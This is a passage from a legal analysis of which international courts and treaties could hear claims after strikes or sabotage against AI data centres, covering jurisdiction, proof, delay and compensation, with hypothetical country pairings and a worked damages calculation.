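By late November 2026, no state appeared to have gone to an international court over the Gulf data centres. Bahrain wrote to the UN in April to demand "full, effective and immediate compensation" from Iran for all its attacks. Khaleej Times' *Bahrain demands 'full compensation' for damages after Iranian attacks during war* (2026) lists a refinery and fuel tanks among the damaged sites, but not the AWS data centre. In November the head of the Gulf Cooperation Council, which represents six Arab monarchies, repeated the demand at the Security Council, according to UA.News' *Gulf countries demand compensation from Iran for attacks*.

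The Gulf states would struggle to find a court with jurisdiction, and they may prefer to bargain over compensation as part of a wider settlement anyway. Bahrain and the UAE have never accepted the optional clause. Iran accepted it in 2023, but only for disputes about the immunity of states and their property. The United States could once have sued Iran under the 1955 Treaty of Amity, but it has since ended that treaty.

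### General consent, and Mali's attempt to do without it

The optional clause would suit a victim state best, because the International Court of Justice (ICJ) could then apply the general ban on force directly instead of relying on a treaty about another subject. Among the great powers, only the United Kingdom could face such a claim.

Even then, the respondent may be able to defeat the claim by invoking the claimant's own exclusions. India's declaration excludes disputes connected with hostilities, armed conflicts and self-defence. Germany's excludes disputes connected with deploying armed forces abroad, so if British forces destroyed a data centre in Germany, Britain could invoke that exclusion. Germany could still sue under the 1957 European Convention for the Peaceful Settlement of Disputes, which binds both countries and sends their legal disputes to the ICJ. None of the other four great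 powers is a party to that convention. Japan's declaration has no exclusion for hostilities, so Japan could sue Britain under the optional clause.

A victim without any of this can still file an application and invite the attacker to consent. Mali did so on 16 September 2025 in its case against Algeria over the destroyed drone. According to the Centre for International Law, Mali relied on the UN Charter and African Union instruments and said the drone had been on a reconnaissance mission over Malian territory. Algeria's foreign ministry said the country would refuse consent.

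Mali directly accused Algeria of using force unlawfully, which is the kind of complaint the owner of a bombed data centre would want its government to make. Mali could be this direct because it was not relying on a treaty clause, but without one, no judge will rule on the complaint unless Algeria consents. Any state could file a similar application against the United States or China, which would at least put its accusation on record.

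### American commercial treaties

The 1955 treaty with Iran was one of a series, and the United States still has similar treaties with several allies. They include the *Japan Friendship Commerce And Navigation Treaty* (1953) and the *Germany Friendship, Commerce, and Navigation Treaty* (1954). The treaty with Denmark was signed in 1951 and published in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Treaty of Friendship, Commerce and Navigation* (1962). Italy, the Netherlands and South Korea also have such treaties, but Britain, Canada and Australia do not.

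Article XXIV of the treaty with Japan and Article XXVII of the treaty with Germany let either side take a dispute about the treaty to the ICJ if diplomacy fails, unless the two agree on another peaceful method. Neither government has to consent again. Either state can withdraw with a year's notice, so if the United States withdrew after a strike, the victim would still have a year to file.

It is harder to find a treaty promise that the strike broke. These treaties guarantee "constant protection and security" to property, but only to the property of one country's citizens and companies in the other country's territory. They would protect a Danish company's data centre in Virginia, but not one in Denmark. A country struck on its own territory would therefore have to rely on the guarantee of freedom of commerce between the two countries, as Iran did in *Oil Platforms*.

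Cloud computing probably counts as "commerce" under a treaty from the 1950s. In 2009 the Court considered an 1858 treaty that gave Costa Rica the right to navigate a river "for the purposes of commerce". Nicaragua argued that the phrase covered only trade in goods. The judges held that states that use a general term in a treaty of unlimited duration must expect its meaning to change over time, and that the phrase included carrying tourists. Answering queries from American customers at a Danish data centre has at least as good a claim to be commerce as carrying tourists does.

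The United States could also invoke the exception for measures necessary to protect its essential security interests. In *Oil Platforms*, the International Court of Justice interpreted the same exception as not covering unlawful force, so it would have to decide whether the strike was lawful self-defence.

Neither China nor Russia has such a treaty with the United States. Iran no longer has one, as the lawyer Mehrdad Mohammadi acknowledged in *Iran’s legal path to holding US accountable for 12-day war* (2025), an interview in the state newspaper Iran Daily. Iran has instead brought a case over the June 2025 attacks, Case A-34, before the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal. On 22 November 2026 an Iranian vice-president said that another complaint, about the 2026 offensive, was almost ready, according to Israel National News' *Iran says it is suing US, Jordan, and Gulf states* (2026). No other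 country has a tribunal of this kind with the United States.

### The Genocide Convention and Sudan's case

Claimants in wartime have often turned to Article IX of the Genocide Convention. It is a poor fit for a strike on an AI facility, because genocide requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. A victim also could not easily copy Ukraine's argument that the attacker had used a false accusation of genocide as a pretext, since the Court rejected it in 2024.

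Reservations to Article IX of the Genocide Convention would stop many claims at the outset. The United States, China, Bahrain and the UAE have all made such reservations, and Japan has never joined the convention.

A reservation can end a case quickly. In March 2025 Sudan sued the UAE, alleging that it was complicit in genocide against the Masalit people of West Darfur through its support for the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group. On 5 May the judges refused Sudan's request for provisional measures by fourteen votes to two, because the UAE's reservation meant that the Court did not even appear to have jurisdiction. They then removed the case from the list by nine votes to seven.

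The Centre for International Law notes that all seven judges in the minority wrote to object to removing the case from the Court's list. If it had stayed, Sudan would have had time to argue fully about the reservation, although it had no other basis for jurisdiction. The Court added that states must obey the convention whether or not they accept its jurisdiction. The UAE nevertheless called the decision "a resounding rejection" of an attempt to exploit the Court, and Sudan cut off diplomatic relations. A government that files a hopeless case after a strike would risk giving the attacker a similar public victory within two months.

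### Sabotage under the Terrorist Bombings Convention

The 1997 International Convention for the Suppression of Terrorist Bombings fits a data centre much better. It covers attacks with explosive or other lethal devices on an "infrastructure facility", defined as a public or private facility that provides services to the public, such as water, energy or communications. Intent to cause extensive destruction is enough, even without intent to kill, if the destruction causes or is likely to cause major economic loss.

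Article 20 sends disputes first to negotiation and then to arbitration. If the two sides cannot organise the arbitration within six months, either can go to the ICJ. The United States and China have made reservations to this article, but Russia and Germany have not. Iran never joined the convention.

Article 19 of the convention excludes the activities of armed forces in an armed conflict, as well as what a state's military forces do as part of their official duties, if other rules of international law govern it. A missile strike by an air force therefore falls outside the convention, while a bomb planted by intelligence agents or hired criminals may fall within it. This gives the victim of an open military attack a weaker claim under the convention than the victim of a covert one. The convention also doesn't cover destructive cyber operations, unless someone can show that malicious code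 is an explosive or lethal device.

The other gap is that the convention may not cover bombings by states themselves. It mostly requires states to criminalise bombings by individuals, help prevent them, and prosecute or extradite suspects. It does not explicitly prohibit a state from carrying out bombings. Bosnia faced a similar problem in its genocide case against Serbia, and in 2007 the Court held that a state with a duty to prevent genocide must also not commit it. But in 2019, in Ukraine's case against Russia under the convention against terrorist financing, the Court held that the convention did not cover financing by a state itself.

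Germany's safer course would be to accuse Russia of failing to stop, investigate or hand over the saboteurs. Ukraine's only successful claim under the financing convention was of this type. Such a claim could end in a ruling that Russia had not cooperated with the police, without a finding that Russia had ordered the attack.

### A route through the aviation agency

Almost every state, including all five great powers, belongs to the 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation. Article 3(c) also forbids a state's military, customs and police aircraft from flying over another state's territory without permission. Under Article 84, if negotiation fails, a member can take a dispute about the convention to the 36-member Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). The loser can appeal to the ICJ. Unlike a permanent member of the Security Council, a member of the ICAO Council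 may not vote on its own dispute.

A state whose data centre was bombed from the air could complain that the bombers or drones had entered its airspace. Bahrain and the UAE could try this against Iran, and China could try it against the United States. The claim would be new and narrow. The judges could rule that the flight was unlawful without ruling on the bombing, and the claim would not cover ballistic missiles, because they are not aircraft.

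The main obstacle is Article 89, which preserves states' freedom of action in war. Its scope is now before the Court in Russia's appeal over Flight MH17. The ICAO Council found that Russia had breached the convention's ban on using weapons against civil aircraft in flight, and Russia argues, among other things, that the convention does not apply in armed conflict. The Centre for International Law describes this as the first appeal against an ICAO Council decision on the merits. Australia and the Netherlands must file their written defence by 29 January 2027. If Russia wins on Article 89, the aviation route will be of little use to the target of a wartime strike.

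The other main aviation treaty is the 1971 Montreal Convention, which Libya used to sue Britain and the United States over the aftermath of the Lockerbie bombing. It protects aircraft and air navigation facilities, so it would matter only if the data centre ran air traffic systems.

### Cables and offshore sites

An attacker can disable a data centre on land by cutting the undersea cables that connect it. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) does not cover the data centre itself, but it requires each state to make it a crime for a ship under its flag to break such a cable on the high seas, deliberately or through negligence. UNCLOS also gives coastal states exclusive jurisdiction over installations in their exclusive economic zones.

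The United States is not a party to UNCLOS. China and Russia have excluded disputes over military activities, but it is less clear whether that exclusion applies when a merchant ship drags its anchor across a cable. To invoke it, the attacking state would have to admit that its forces were behind the incident, which it might prefer to deny. If it denied involvement, the victim could still argue that the flag state had failed to prosecute the crew. Abuwasel (2026), in *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes*, warns that UNCLOS gives jurisdiction in such matters mainly to flag states. A victim would therefore depend on the cooperation of the country that registered the ship, and saboteurs can choose that country in advance.

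### Human rights courts

In April 1999 NATO aircraft bombed the headquarters of Serbian state television in Belgrade and killed sixteen people. Like a data centre, the building was communications infrastructure, and NATO said it served the enemy's war effort. Relatives of the dead and a survivor brought a complaint against seventeen NATO members, including Britain and France, to the European Court of Human Rights. In *Banković* (2001), the judges unanimously rejected the complaint without considering whether the bombing was lawful. They held that bombing people did not bring them within the attacking state's jurisdiction, so the European Convention on Human Rights did not apply.

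The court has since moved away from that position. In July 2025, in a case brought by Ukraine and the Netherlands, it held Russia responsible for attacks on parts of Ukraine that Russian forces did not control. The convention also protects companies' property, so the owner of a destroyed data centre could complain directly to the court.

The European Court of Human Rights can judge Russia only for what it did before 16 September 2022, when it stopped being a party to the European Convention on Human Rights. Britain and France are the only great powers still party to the convention. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights can examine complaints against the United States, but its findings are not binding. China and Japan belong to no regional human rights court.

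### The owner's own claim

A company can't sue at the ICJ, but an investment treaty may let it start an arbitration against a foreign government. These treaties protect investments in the territory of the state that signed them, so the company would normally bring its claim against the government of the country where the data centre was located, not the government that attacked it.

Hickey and colleagues, lawyers at Mayer Brown, explain that many investment treaties promise "full protection and security", which requires the host state to take reasonable care to protect an investment from harm. A British company brought a claim against Sri Lanka under such a promise after a shrimp farm in which it had invested was destroyed during a government operation against Tamil rebels in 1987. In 1990 the arbitrators awarded the company $460,000 because the government had not taken reasonable precautions,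 although they did not find it proved that soldiers had destroyed the farm.

Amazon would have a harder time. It would need to show that Bahrain or the UAE could reasonably have stopped the drones, and treaties often exempt measures taken for essential security. It would also need an investment treaty to bring a claim under, and the United States has one with Bahrain but not with the UAE, where the damage was greater. If Amazon owns its Emirati sites through a subsidiary in a third country, it may be able to use that country's treaty with the UAE.

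A facility's owner can sue the attacker under an investment treaty only if the attacker controls the territory. Several tribunals have let Ukrainian companies sue Russia under the Russian-Ukrainian investment treaty over property in Crimea, because Russia had annexed the peninsula. A government that carries out a drone strike without occupying the territory does not have that control.

Alternatively, the owner's government could take up its claim. Abuwasel, a litigator, points to a discouraging precedent from the Spanish-American War of 1898, when the US Navy cut telegraph cables belonging to the British-owned Cuba Submarine Telegraph Company. Britain sought compensation before a tribunal that the two governments had agreed to set up, and lost in 1923. The arbitrators held that cutting the cables was a legitimate act of war and that the United States owed nothing. The company's Spanish concessions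 had also required it to carry official messages, which tied it to Spain's war effort.

Abuwasel concludes that private claims against Iran or any other belligerent are very unlikely to succeed. That is probably right if the data centre was doing military work during an existing war. The award is much weaker authority on peacetime attacks, such as the sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe, because the arbitrators were excusing a lawful act of war.

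### The International Criminal Court

The members of the International Criminal Court (ICC) gave it only a narrow power to prosecute leaders for aggression, which would seem to include an unprovoked strike. Under Article 15 *bis* of the ICC's Statute, the court may not try anyone for aggression committed by a non-member's nationals or on a non-member's territory. This excludes American, Chinese and Russian leaders. Britain and France are members but have not ratified the amendments on aggression. The Security Council can lift these limits by referring a case, but any great power can veto the referral.

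The ICC can try a person of any nationality for a war crime committed on a member's territory, including an intentional attack on a civilian object. Japan, Germany and Denmark are members, so a Chinese or American commander who ordered an attack on a civilian data centre there could in theory face a warrant. The prosecutor would have to show that an armed conflict existed. A missile strike by one state on another normally creates one by itself, but covert sabotage might not.

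Neither Bahrain nor the UAE is a member of the International Criminal Court (ICC). *Indiscriminate Fire* (2026), a report by the Jerusalem Institute of Justice, an Israeli advocacy group, proposes bringing Iran's missile campaign before the court through Jordan and Cyprus, two members where debris fell. This might support charges over harm in those two countries, but it would not give the ICC jurisdiction over drones that hit a building in the UAE.

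### Four hypothetical strikes

The table applies these routes to four pairs of countries, with Denmark as the allied state. It assumes that the attacker does not agree after the strike to let a court hear the case.

| Route | United States strikes a site in China | China strikes a site in Japan | Russia sabotages a site in Germany | United States strikes a site in Denmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optional clause | No: neither has a declaration | No: China has no declaration | No: Russia has no declaration | No: the United States has no declaration |
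| US commercial treaty | No treaty with an ICJ clause | Not relevant | Not relevant | Yes, for harm to trade between the two countries |
| Genocide Convention | No: both made reservations | No: China made a reservation and Japan is not a party | Jurisdiction possible, but no realistic claim | No: the United States made a reservation |
| Terrorist Bombings Convention | No: both made reservations | No: China made a reservation | Yes, for explosives or arson by agents; no for cyber operations or military forces | No: the United States made a reservation |
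| Chicago Convention | Perhaps, if aircraft or drones crossed the border | Perhaps, on the same condition | Only if the saboteurs used state drones | Perhaps, if aircraft or drones crossed the border |
| UNCLOS | No: the United States is not a party | Cables and offshore sites only; military activities excluded | Cables and offshore sites only; military activities excluded | No: the United States is not a party |
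| Human rights court | None | None | No: Russia left the system in 2022 | None with binding powers |
| ICC, aggression | No | No | No | No |
| ICC, war crimes | No: neither is a member | Yes, against individuals | Only if there was an armed conflict | Yes, against individuals |

China would have the least recourse of the four victims, although it is the only great power among them. This is partly a result of its own choices, because a state that reserves against an ICJ clause to avoid being sued usually cannot sue under it either. The American and Chinese reservations therefore protect each country from the other. These two countries are also the most likely rivals in the kind of contest that *Superintelligence Strategy* describes.

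Denmark would have the best claim at the ICJ, because the United States gave it consent to the court's jurisdiction decades ago, when it did not expect to attack Denmark. Germany could begin the slow procedure under the Terrorist Bombings Convention if the saboteurs used incendiary devices, but it would probably have no court to turn to if they destroyed the same servers with malicious code. Japan could ask the ICC to investigate Chinese commanders over a missile attack but would have no obvious way to sue China itself.

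Most of these routes would be unavailable after a strike on a data centre in Taiwan. Taiwan is not a party to the ICJ's Statute or a member of the ICC, and China would argue that the matter was internal.

### How the owner's nationality changes the answer

A state always has its own claim when another state attacks its territory, no matter who owns the building. If China destroyed an American company's data centre in Osaka, Japan could bring a claim for the attack on its territory, while the United States could claim only for the loss to its company. Each would need a court with jurisdiction over China.

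International law generally gives a company the nationality of the country where it is incorporated. In *Barcelona Traction* (1970), the ICJ rejected a Belgian claim over a company that was mostly owned by Belgians but incorporated in Canada. Technology companies often run foreign sites through local subsidiaries. If an Emirati subsidiary owned the damaged AWS buildings, the United States could not ordinarily claim for the damage just because the parent company is American.

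Ownership by a company from a third country seldom gives a court jurisdiction. Suppose a German company owned the Chinese site that the United States attacked. Germany has a commercial treaty with the United States and an undisputed right to bring a claim on the company's behalf. But the treaty covers German property in the United States and trade between the two countries, so it wouldn't cover a building in China unless the building's destruction interrupted that trade.

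The host state may have a stronger case if a company from the attacking state owns the facility. If the United States struck a data centre in Denmark that Amazon owned and used to serve American customers, Denmark would avoid the problem that defeated Iran's claim in *Oil Platforms*.

### When a third state is involved

The ICJ will not decide a case if it would first have to judge the conduct of a state that has not consented to its jurisdiction. Lawyers call this the *Monetary Gold* rule, after a 1954 judgment about looted gold. Britain hoped to put Albania's share of the gold towards the debt Albania owed it from the Corfu Channel case. Italy claimed the same share as compensation for Albania's seizure of an Italian-controlled bank, and sued Britain, France and the United States, which all accepted the court's jurisdiction. The judges still refused to decide Italy's claim, because they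 would have had to rule on whether Albania had acted unlawfully, and Albania was not a party to the case.

Portugal sued Australia at the International Court of Justice for making a treaty with Indonesia over the seabed off East Timor, which Indonesia had invaded. In 1995 the court declined to decide the case because it would first have had to rule on whether Indonesia's presence in East Timor was lawful, and Indonesia had not consented to the court's jurisdiction.

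The rule has limits. In 1992 the Court let Nauru sue Australia alone over phosphate mining, although Australia had administered the island jointly with Britain and New Zealand, because it could assess Australia's conduct without first ruling on theirs. If two states bombed an AI facility together, the victim could therefore sue whichever one had accepted jurisdiction. In *Nicaragua* the Court also rejected the American argument that it could not proceed without El Salvador and other neighbours.

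A claim against a state that only helped with an attack is more vulnerable. Iran has accused Bahrain, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, the UAE and Jordan of letting the United States and Israel use their territory for the 2026 attacks. In a letter to the Security Council, Iran demanded full reparation from all five, according to The National's *Iran demands compensation from Gulf states* (2026). Israel National News reports that, according to an Iranian official, Jordan and several Gulf countries now face claims in Iranian and international courts, but he did not name the international courts. To hold Jordan responsible for helping an unlawful attack, the ICJ would first have to decide that the attack was unlawful, even though the United States and Israel would not be parties to the case.

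A claimant might try to avoid this by relying on another body's earlier finding. Portugal tried this with UN resolutions on East Timor. The Court did not rule out the idea, but held that those resolutions did not settle the point. Bahrain says that the Security Council declared Iran's attacks on its neighbours a violation of international law in Resolution 2817, adopted in March 2026. A Gulf state that sued a supplier of Iran's drones could argue that the Court need only accept what the Council had already decided. A claimant could not make this argument about a great power's own strike, because that power could veto the resolution.

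The same problem would arise if American aircraft flew from a base in Japan to hit a data centre in China. Japan has accepted the optional clause, so China could accept it too, wait the twelve months that Japan requires before a new participant can sue it, and then bring a case. But to hold Japan responsible for assisting the attack, the judges would first have to decide whether the attack was lawful, and the United States would not have consented to their deciding that.

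## Evidence, delay and remedies in a case about an AI facility

Once a court has jurisdiction over a strike on an AI facility, the claimant must prove that the defendant carried it out. That is easy when the attacker takes credit, as Iran's Revolutionary Guards did in the Gulf. Covert sabotage is much harder to prove. If malicious code wrecked a data centre's cooling system, the best evidence might be orders and computer logs in the attacking government's own files. If that government had worked through criminals, the claimant might also have to show that it had effective control of their operation, the test from *Nicaragua*.

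### What Corfu Channel allows judges to infer

On 22 October 1946 the British destroyers *Saumarez* and *Volage* struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 men died. Britain argued that two Yugoslav warships had laid the mines with Albania's help. It relied on Karel Kovacic, a former Yugoslav officer who said he had seen mines being loaded onto the ships, and offered no evidence that Albania had laid the mines itself. In *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), the International Court of Justice held that Kovacic's testimony did not prove where the mines had gone. The court said that such a serious charge required more certainty, and concluded that the minelayers remained unknown.

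Britain won on a narrower claim, that Albania must have known about the minefield. The judges held that a state's control of its territory does not by itself prove that it knew of an unlawful act there, and does not shift the burden of proof. But that control can keep the victim from getting direct evidence. The judges therefore allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact", provided the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt.

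Albania had watched the channel closely and had fired towards British cruisers that May. When it protested to the UN about British minesweeping in November, it did not mention the mines. The nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore, and naval experts appointed by the Court estimated that the minelayers had spent at least two hours in the area. On a moonless night in January 1949, the experts tested what a lookout could notice from a monastery where Albania had kept a post. They heard a motor boat without lights 1,800 metres away and could still see it at about 1,900 metres. By eleven votes to five, the judges held Albania responsible for the explosions because it had not warned the ships.

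Judge Milovan Zoričić of Yugoslavia was not convinced. He pointed out that nobody knew the date of the minelaying or the weather that night, and that the monastery was 2,000 metres from the nearest mine. He also thought it unsafe to infer much from the silence of a new and inexperienced government.

If investigators in a sabotage case traced the malicious code to a server in Russia, Russia could owe an explanation under *Corfu Channel*, but the server's location alone would not prove that Russia had launched the attack or known about it. Evidence that Russia's security services had monitored the server and later refused to investigate would strengthen the claim. The claimant might then win a finding that Russia had knowingly let its territory be used against another state, without proving who wrote the code. Even that would be difficult, because malicious traffic is much harder to notice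 than a ship laying mines near the coast.

The judges used the same reasoning against Myanmar in November 2026. According to Akin, they drew inferences more freely where Myanmar controlled the information, had kept investigators out or had failed to investigate properly, but they did not lower the standard of proof. Klamberg (2026) argues in *The Only Reasonable Inference* that courts need a method for testing whether the evidence supports each alternative explanation and whether that explanation rules out the alleged one. This would also help in a sabotage case, where an accidental electrical fire would clear the accused government but a criminal gang's involvement would not if the government had hired the gang.

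### Secret evidence

Article 49 of the Statute lets the ICJ ask a state for documents and take formal note of a refusal, but the Court cannot force the state to produce them. In *Corfu Channel* the judges asked Britain for the XCU naval orders, which might have shown that the ships were on a spying mission. Britain pleaded naval secrecy, and its witnesses would not answer questions about the orders. The judges drew no adverse conclusion, partly because the British ships had not opened fire even after two of them hit mines. A government accused of sabotage could likewise withhold its orders, and it would probably not lose the case for that reason alone.

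A claimant that has intercepted the attacker's messages must either reveal them, and perhaps how it intercepted them, or leave them out of its case. The Court can close a hearing to the public, but it has no procedure for relying on evidence that the other side may not see.

The attacked state might instead break into the attacker's network to copy the logs. Britain did something similar in November 1946, when it swept the Corfu Channel against Albania's wishes and took two mines. It said it had to secure the evidence before anyone removed it. The judges unanimously held that the sweep violated Albania's sovereignty, and warned that only powerful states could use a right to seize evidence this way. They still relied on the mines, and the only remedy Albania received was a declaration that Britain had broken the law.

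A safer course is to ask for an interim order to preserve evidence. The Court's 2020 order against Myanmar included this duty, and Myanmar breached it, as Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026) reported. Such a request would also suit the owner of a data centre that the attacker has already destroyed, because the logs may still exist.

### Proving that an AI system was dangerous

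An attacker that admitted the strike would probably say it had prevented a future danger. It might claim that the AI system was about to give a rival overwhelming military power, or that the system's developers could no longer control it.

The law leaves little room for this defence. In *Nicaragua*, the Court left open whether a state may use force against an imminent attack. In 2005, in *Armed Activities*, the Democratic Republic of the Congo's case over Uganda's invasion, it held that self-defence does not allow force to protect "perceived security interests". The attacker might also plead necessity, a separate defence for a state facing a grave and imminent peril. In 1997, in a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube, the Court said that even a distant peril could count as imminent if it was certain and inevitable. But necessity cannot excuse aggression, and few forecasts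 about AI are close to certain.

If the judges examined the danger at all, they would need answers to at least these questions:

- What could the system do on the day of the strike, and what did the attacker know about it then?
- Did the facility train or run that system, or only ordinary cloud services?
- Did anyone intend to use the system against the attacker, and how soon?
- Would destroying the building remove the danger, or did copies of the model exist elsewhere?
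- Had the attacker complained first, or proposed inspections?

The final question could be decisive, since the lack of an earlier complaint counted against the United States in *Oil Platforms*.

The developer would have the best evidence, including training records, internal safety tests and the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). But the strike might have destroyed some of this, and the developer's government would not want to show the rest to the state that carried out the strike. Outside testers, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, could describe the models they had examined, though a secret military model would probably not be among them. Former employees could testify, as David MacMichael did in *Nicaragua*. The Court could also appoint its own experts, as it did in *Corfu Channel*, but they would need access to the weights to check the attacker's claims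 properly.

The attacker might argue that the judges should draw inferences in its favour because the victim controls this evidence. *Corfu Channel* gives this argument only weak support, since the judges in that case relaxed their approach to proof for the victim of an unlawful act. A state that has used force would still have to prove its own defence with what it knew before the strike.

### When a shared data centre is a lawful target

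Whether a state may start an attack and what it may hit during a war are separate legal questions, so an aggressor can hit a lawful military target and a state acting in self-defence can unlawfully bomb a civilian one. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, by Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt (March 2026), therefore considers only whether the data centres were lawful targets, not whether Iran had a right to attack the UAE and Bahrain.

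A building is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. Klonowska and Schmitt apply this test to each site, so a general contract between Amazon and the Pentagon is not enough, but using the site to store military intelligence or run military AI would be. Like UNIDIR, they found no public evidence of military use at the Gulf sites. American rules normally require cloud contractors to keep military data in the United States or on its bases, which makes sensitive American use of those sites less likely.

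In case of doubt, the attacker must presume the building is civilian. Iranian state television said the Revolutionary Guards had struck "to identify the role" of the centres in supporting the enemy. If that was the purpose, it did not justify the strikes, because an attacker must identify a target's role before attacking it.

Lawyers disagree about whether damage to the civilian part of a building counts as civilian harm when soldiers also use the building. The United States and Israel treat the whole building as a military objective, so they do not count damage to civilian servers inside when they weigh civilian harm against military advantage. The International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, says this damage counts. On that view, the attacker must also consider a narrower method, such as a cyber operation that disables only the military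 servers. The Intercept presented this duty as a general rule, but Klonowska and Schmitt had described it as part of the Red Cross view. Both sides agree that an attacker must consider foreseeable deaths and injuries outside the building, such as those that would result if hospitals lost essential systems.

*AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, by Moffet and Travers, takes a stricter view, calling Iran's strikes likely war crimes and concluding that the laws of war generally prohibit attacks on data centres. They argue that a missile cannot hit only the military servers in a building, and that the same site may support water supplies, transport and medical records. This is a strong argument that many such attacks would cause excessive civilian harm, but it does not show that an attack on a shared building is always indiscriminate. They accept that active military use can make a data centre a military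 objective, and on the American view the building itself would then be a lawful target.

Both articles also say that governments should separate military computing from civilian computing where they can. This duty falls on the state that uses the data centre, so it could embarrass a claimant that had put military systems on the same servers as its hospitals' systems. The failure to separate them would not by itself make the attack lawful.

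Ioannis Kalpouzos, an international law scholar at Harvard, told The Intercept that a facility could become a target if it was currently training a model for use in military operations. Klonowska and Schmitt agree that past training is not enough. A data centre training a model for commercial customers does not become a military objective merely because another government fears what the model might become. The attacker would need evidence of present or planned military use. An argument that the model poses a general danger to humanity would not meet that test, even if it was the attacker's main reason for the strike.

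### How long a ruling takes

The table shows the time from filing in completed months, or in days for most interim orders. The dates for The Gambia's case come from Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026).

| Case and year filed | Interim order | Jurisdiction | Merits | Compensation fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corfu Channel, 1947 | None | 10 months | 1 year 10 months | 2 years 6 months |
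| Tehran hostages, 1979 | 16 days | With the merits | 5 months | Claim dropped |
| Nicaragua v. United States, 1984 | 31 days | 7 months | 2 years 2 months | Claim dropped |
| Oil Platforms, 1992 | None | 4 years 1 month | 11 years | None due |
| Armed Activities (DRC v. Uganda), 1999 | 1 year | With the merits | 6 years 5 months | 22 years 7 months |
| South China Sea, 2013 | None | 2 years 9 months | 3 years 5 months | Not requested |
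| Certain Iranian Assets, 2016 | None | 2 years 7 months | 6 years 9 months | Pending |
| Alleged Violations, 2018 | 79 days | 2 years 6 months | Pending | Pending |
| The Gambia v. Myanmar, 2019 | 73 days | 2 years 8 months | 7 years | Pending |
| Ukraine v. Russia (genocide case), 2022 | 18 days | 1 year 11 months | Pending | Claim dismissed |

The one-year figure for Congo's interim order is misleading, because Congo did not request the order until June 2000 and got it twelve days later. The hostages case was quick because Iran did not appear and the main facts were public. An openly admitted strike might also produce a fairly short case, but the Court had far fewer cases in 1980 than it does now. In The Gambia's case, the judges took almost ten months to deliberate after the hearings ended on 29 January 2026, according to *ICJ*, a page by the UN's investigators on Myanmar (IIMM). South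 Africa sued Israel in December 2023, and Israel's last written pleading is not due until 22 May 2029, the Mail & Guardian reported.

AI changes a great deal over such periods. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of task a model can complete in half its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March 2026, at at least 16 hours. The three years between those dates are less than half the time The Gambia waited for its judgment.

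The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), estimated that a stricter version of METR's measure, which requires success 80 per cent of the time, doubles every 4.2 months. At that rate, the length of task AI can complete would grow by about a tenth in 18 days and about eighty-fold in the time *Nicaragua* took to reach the merits.

That calculation shows the scale of the delay and is not a forecast. METR considers its results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, which mostly involve software. A correction in March 2026 also lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. The measure does not show whether a model is dangerous, and the rapid trend may not last.

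Later progress in AI should make little legal difference, because the judges would ask what the attacker knew when it struck. But by the time they ruled on the merits, the developer would probably have replaced the model the attacker said it feared. Only an interim order could arrive while that model was still in use.

### What the judges could order

Cessation means stopping an ongoing breach. A single missile strike may leave nothing to stop, but after a cyber operation the attacker may still have access to the network, and the judges could order it to end the intrusion. They can also require guarantees that the attacker will not repeat the breach, as they did with Myanmar. In *LaGrand*, though, they found that an American programme to inform arrested foreigners of their rights was sufficient assurance.

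Restitution means restoring what the victim had before the attack. If the attacker had stolen a copy of the weights, returning that copy would achieve little. An order to delete every copy would be more useful, but nobody could easily verify that the attacker had obeyed it. The parties would therefore argue mostly about compensation.

*Corfu Channel* is again the simplest precedent. In December 1949 the Court awarded Britain £843,947. Of this, £700,087 was for the *Saumarez*, a total loss, based on what it would have cost to replace her in 1946. The rest was for repairs to the *Volage* and for the dead and injured sailors. For AI chips, this approach would give the owner the cost of equivalent equipment on the day of the strike, even if the owner had paid much more a few years earlier.

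In *Armed Activities* the judges had to estimate damage from a war in which many records had disappeared or never existed. Congo asked for more than $11 billion, and on 9 February 2022 the Court awarded $325 million, of which $225 million was for harm to people, $40 million for property and $60 million for natural resources. The Court appointed four experts and weighed their findings against UN reports and other evidence. Congo claimed compensation for 180,000 civilian deaths, but the judges thought the evidence supported 10,000 to 15,000 in Ituri, the region that Uganda had occupied.

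The judges then awarded a global sum for each kind of damage, "within the range of possibilities indicated by the evidence" and taking fairness into account, rather than multiplying a number of deaths by a fixed sum. This let Congo recover something without documents for each victim, but the judges never showed how they had reached $225 million. They still awarded nothing for alleged damage to the national electricity company, because Congo had not proved it. They also rejected a claim for billions of dollars in harm to the whole economy, because the link to Uganda's unlawful acts was not direct and certain enough.

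These hypothetical figures illustrate how a claim for a destroyed data centre might work. The site had 20,000 AI chips, half rented to customers and half training a new model. The owner had paid $30,000 for each chip, but equivalent chips cost $20,000 on the day of the strike. Replacing them took 180 days, and computing time cost $2 per chip per hour. The owner's savings on electricity and other costs equalled 40 per cent of its lost rental income. The last surviving copy of the new model's weights was 30 days old.

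| Hypothetical loss | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed chips | 20,000 × $20,000 | $400.0 million |
| Lost service | 10,000 chips × 180 days × 24 hours × $2, less 40% | $51.8 million |
| Lost model weights | 10,000 chips × 30 days × 24 hours × $2 | $14.4 million |
| Total | | $466.2 million |

*Corfu Channel* does not support claiming the original price of the chips, which would add $200 million. If no copy of the weights had survived and training had run for 90 days, repeating it would cost $43.2 million, bringing the total to $495 million. The owner might also claim $1 billion in profits it expected from releasing the model before its competitors. The judges would probably reject that as too speculative, as they rejected Congo's claim for harm to its economy. They would also reduce the $51.8 million if the owner had moved customers to another site.

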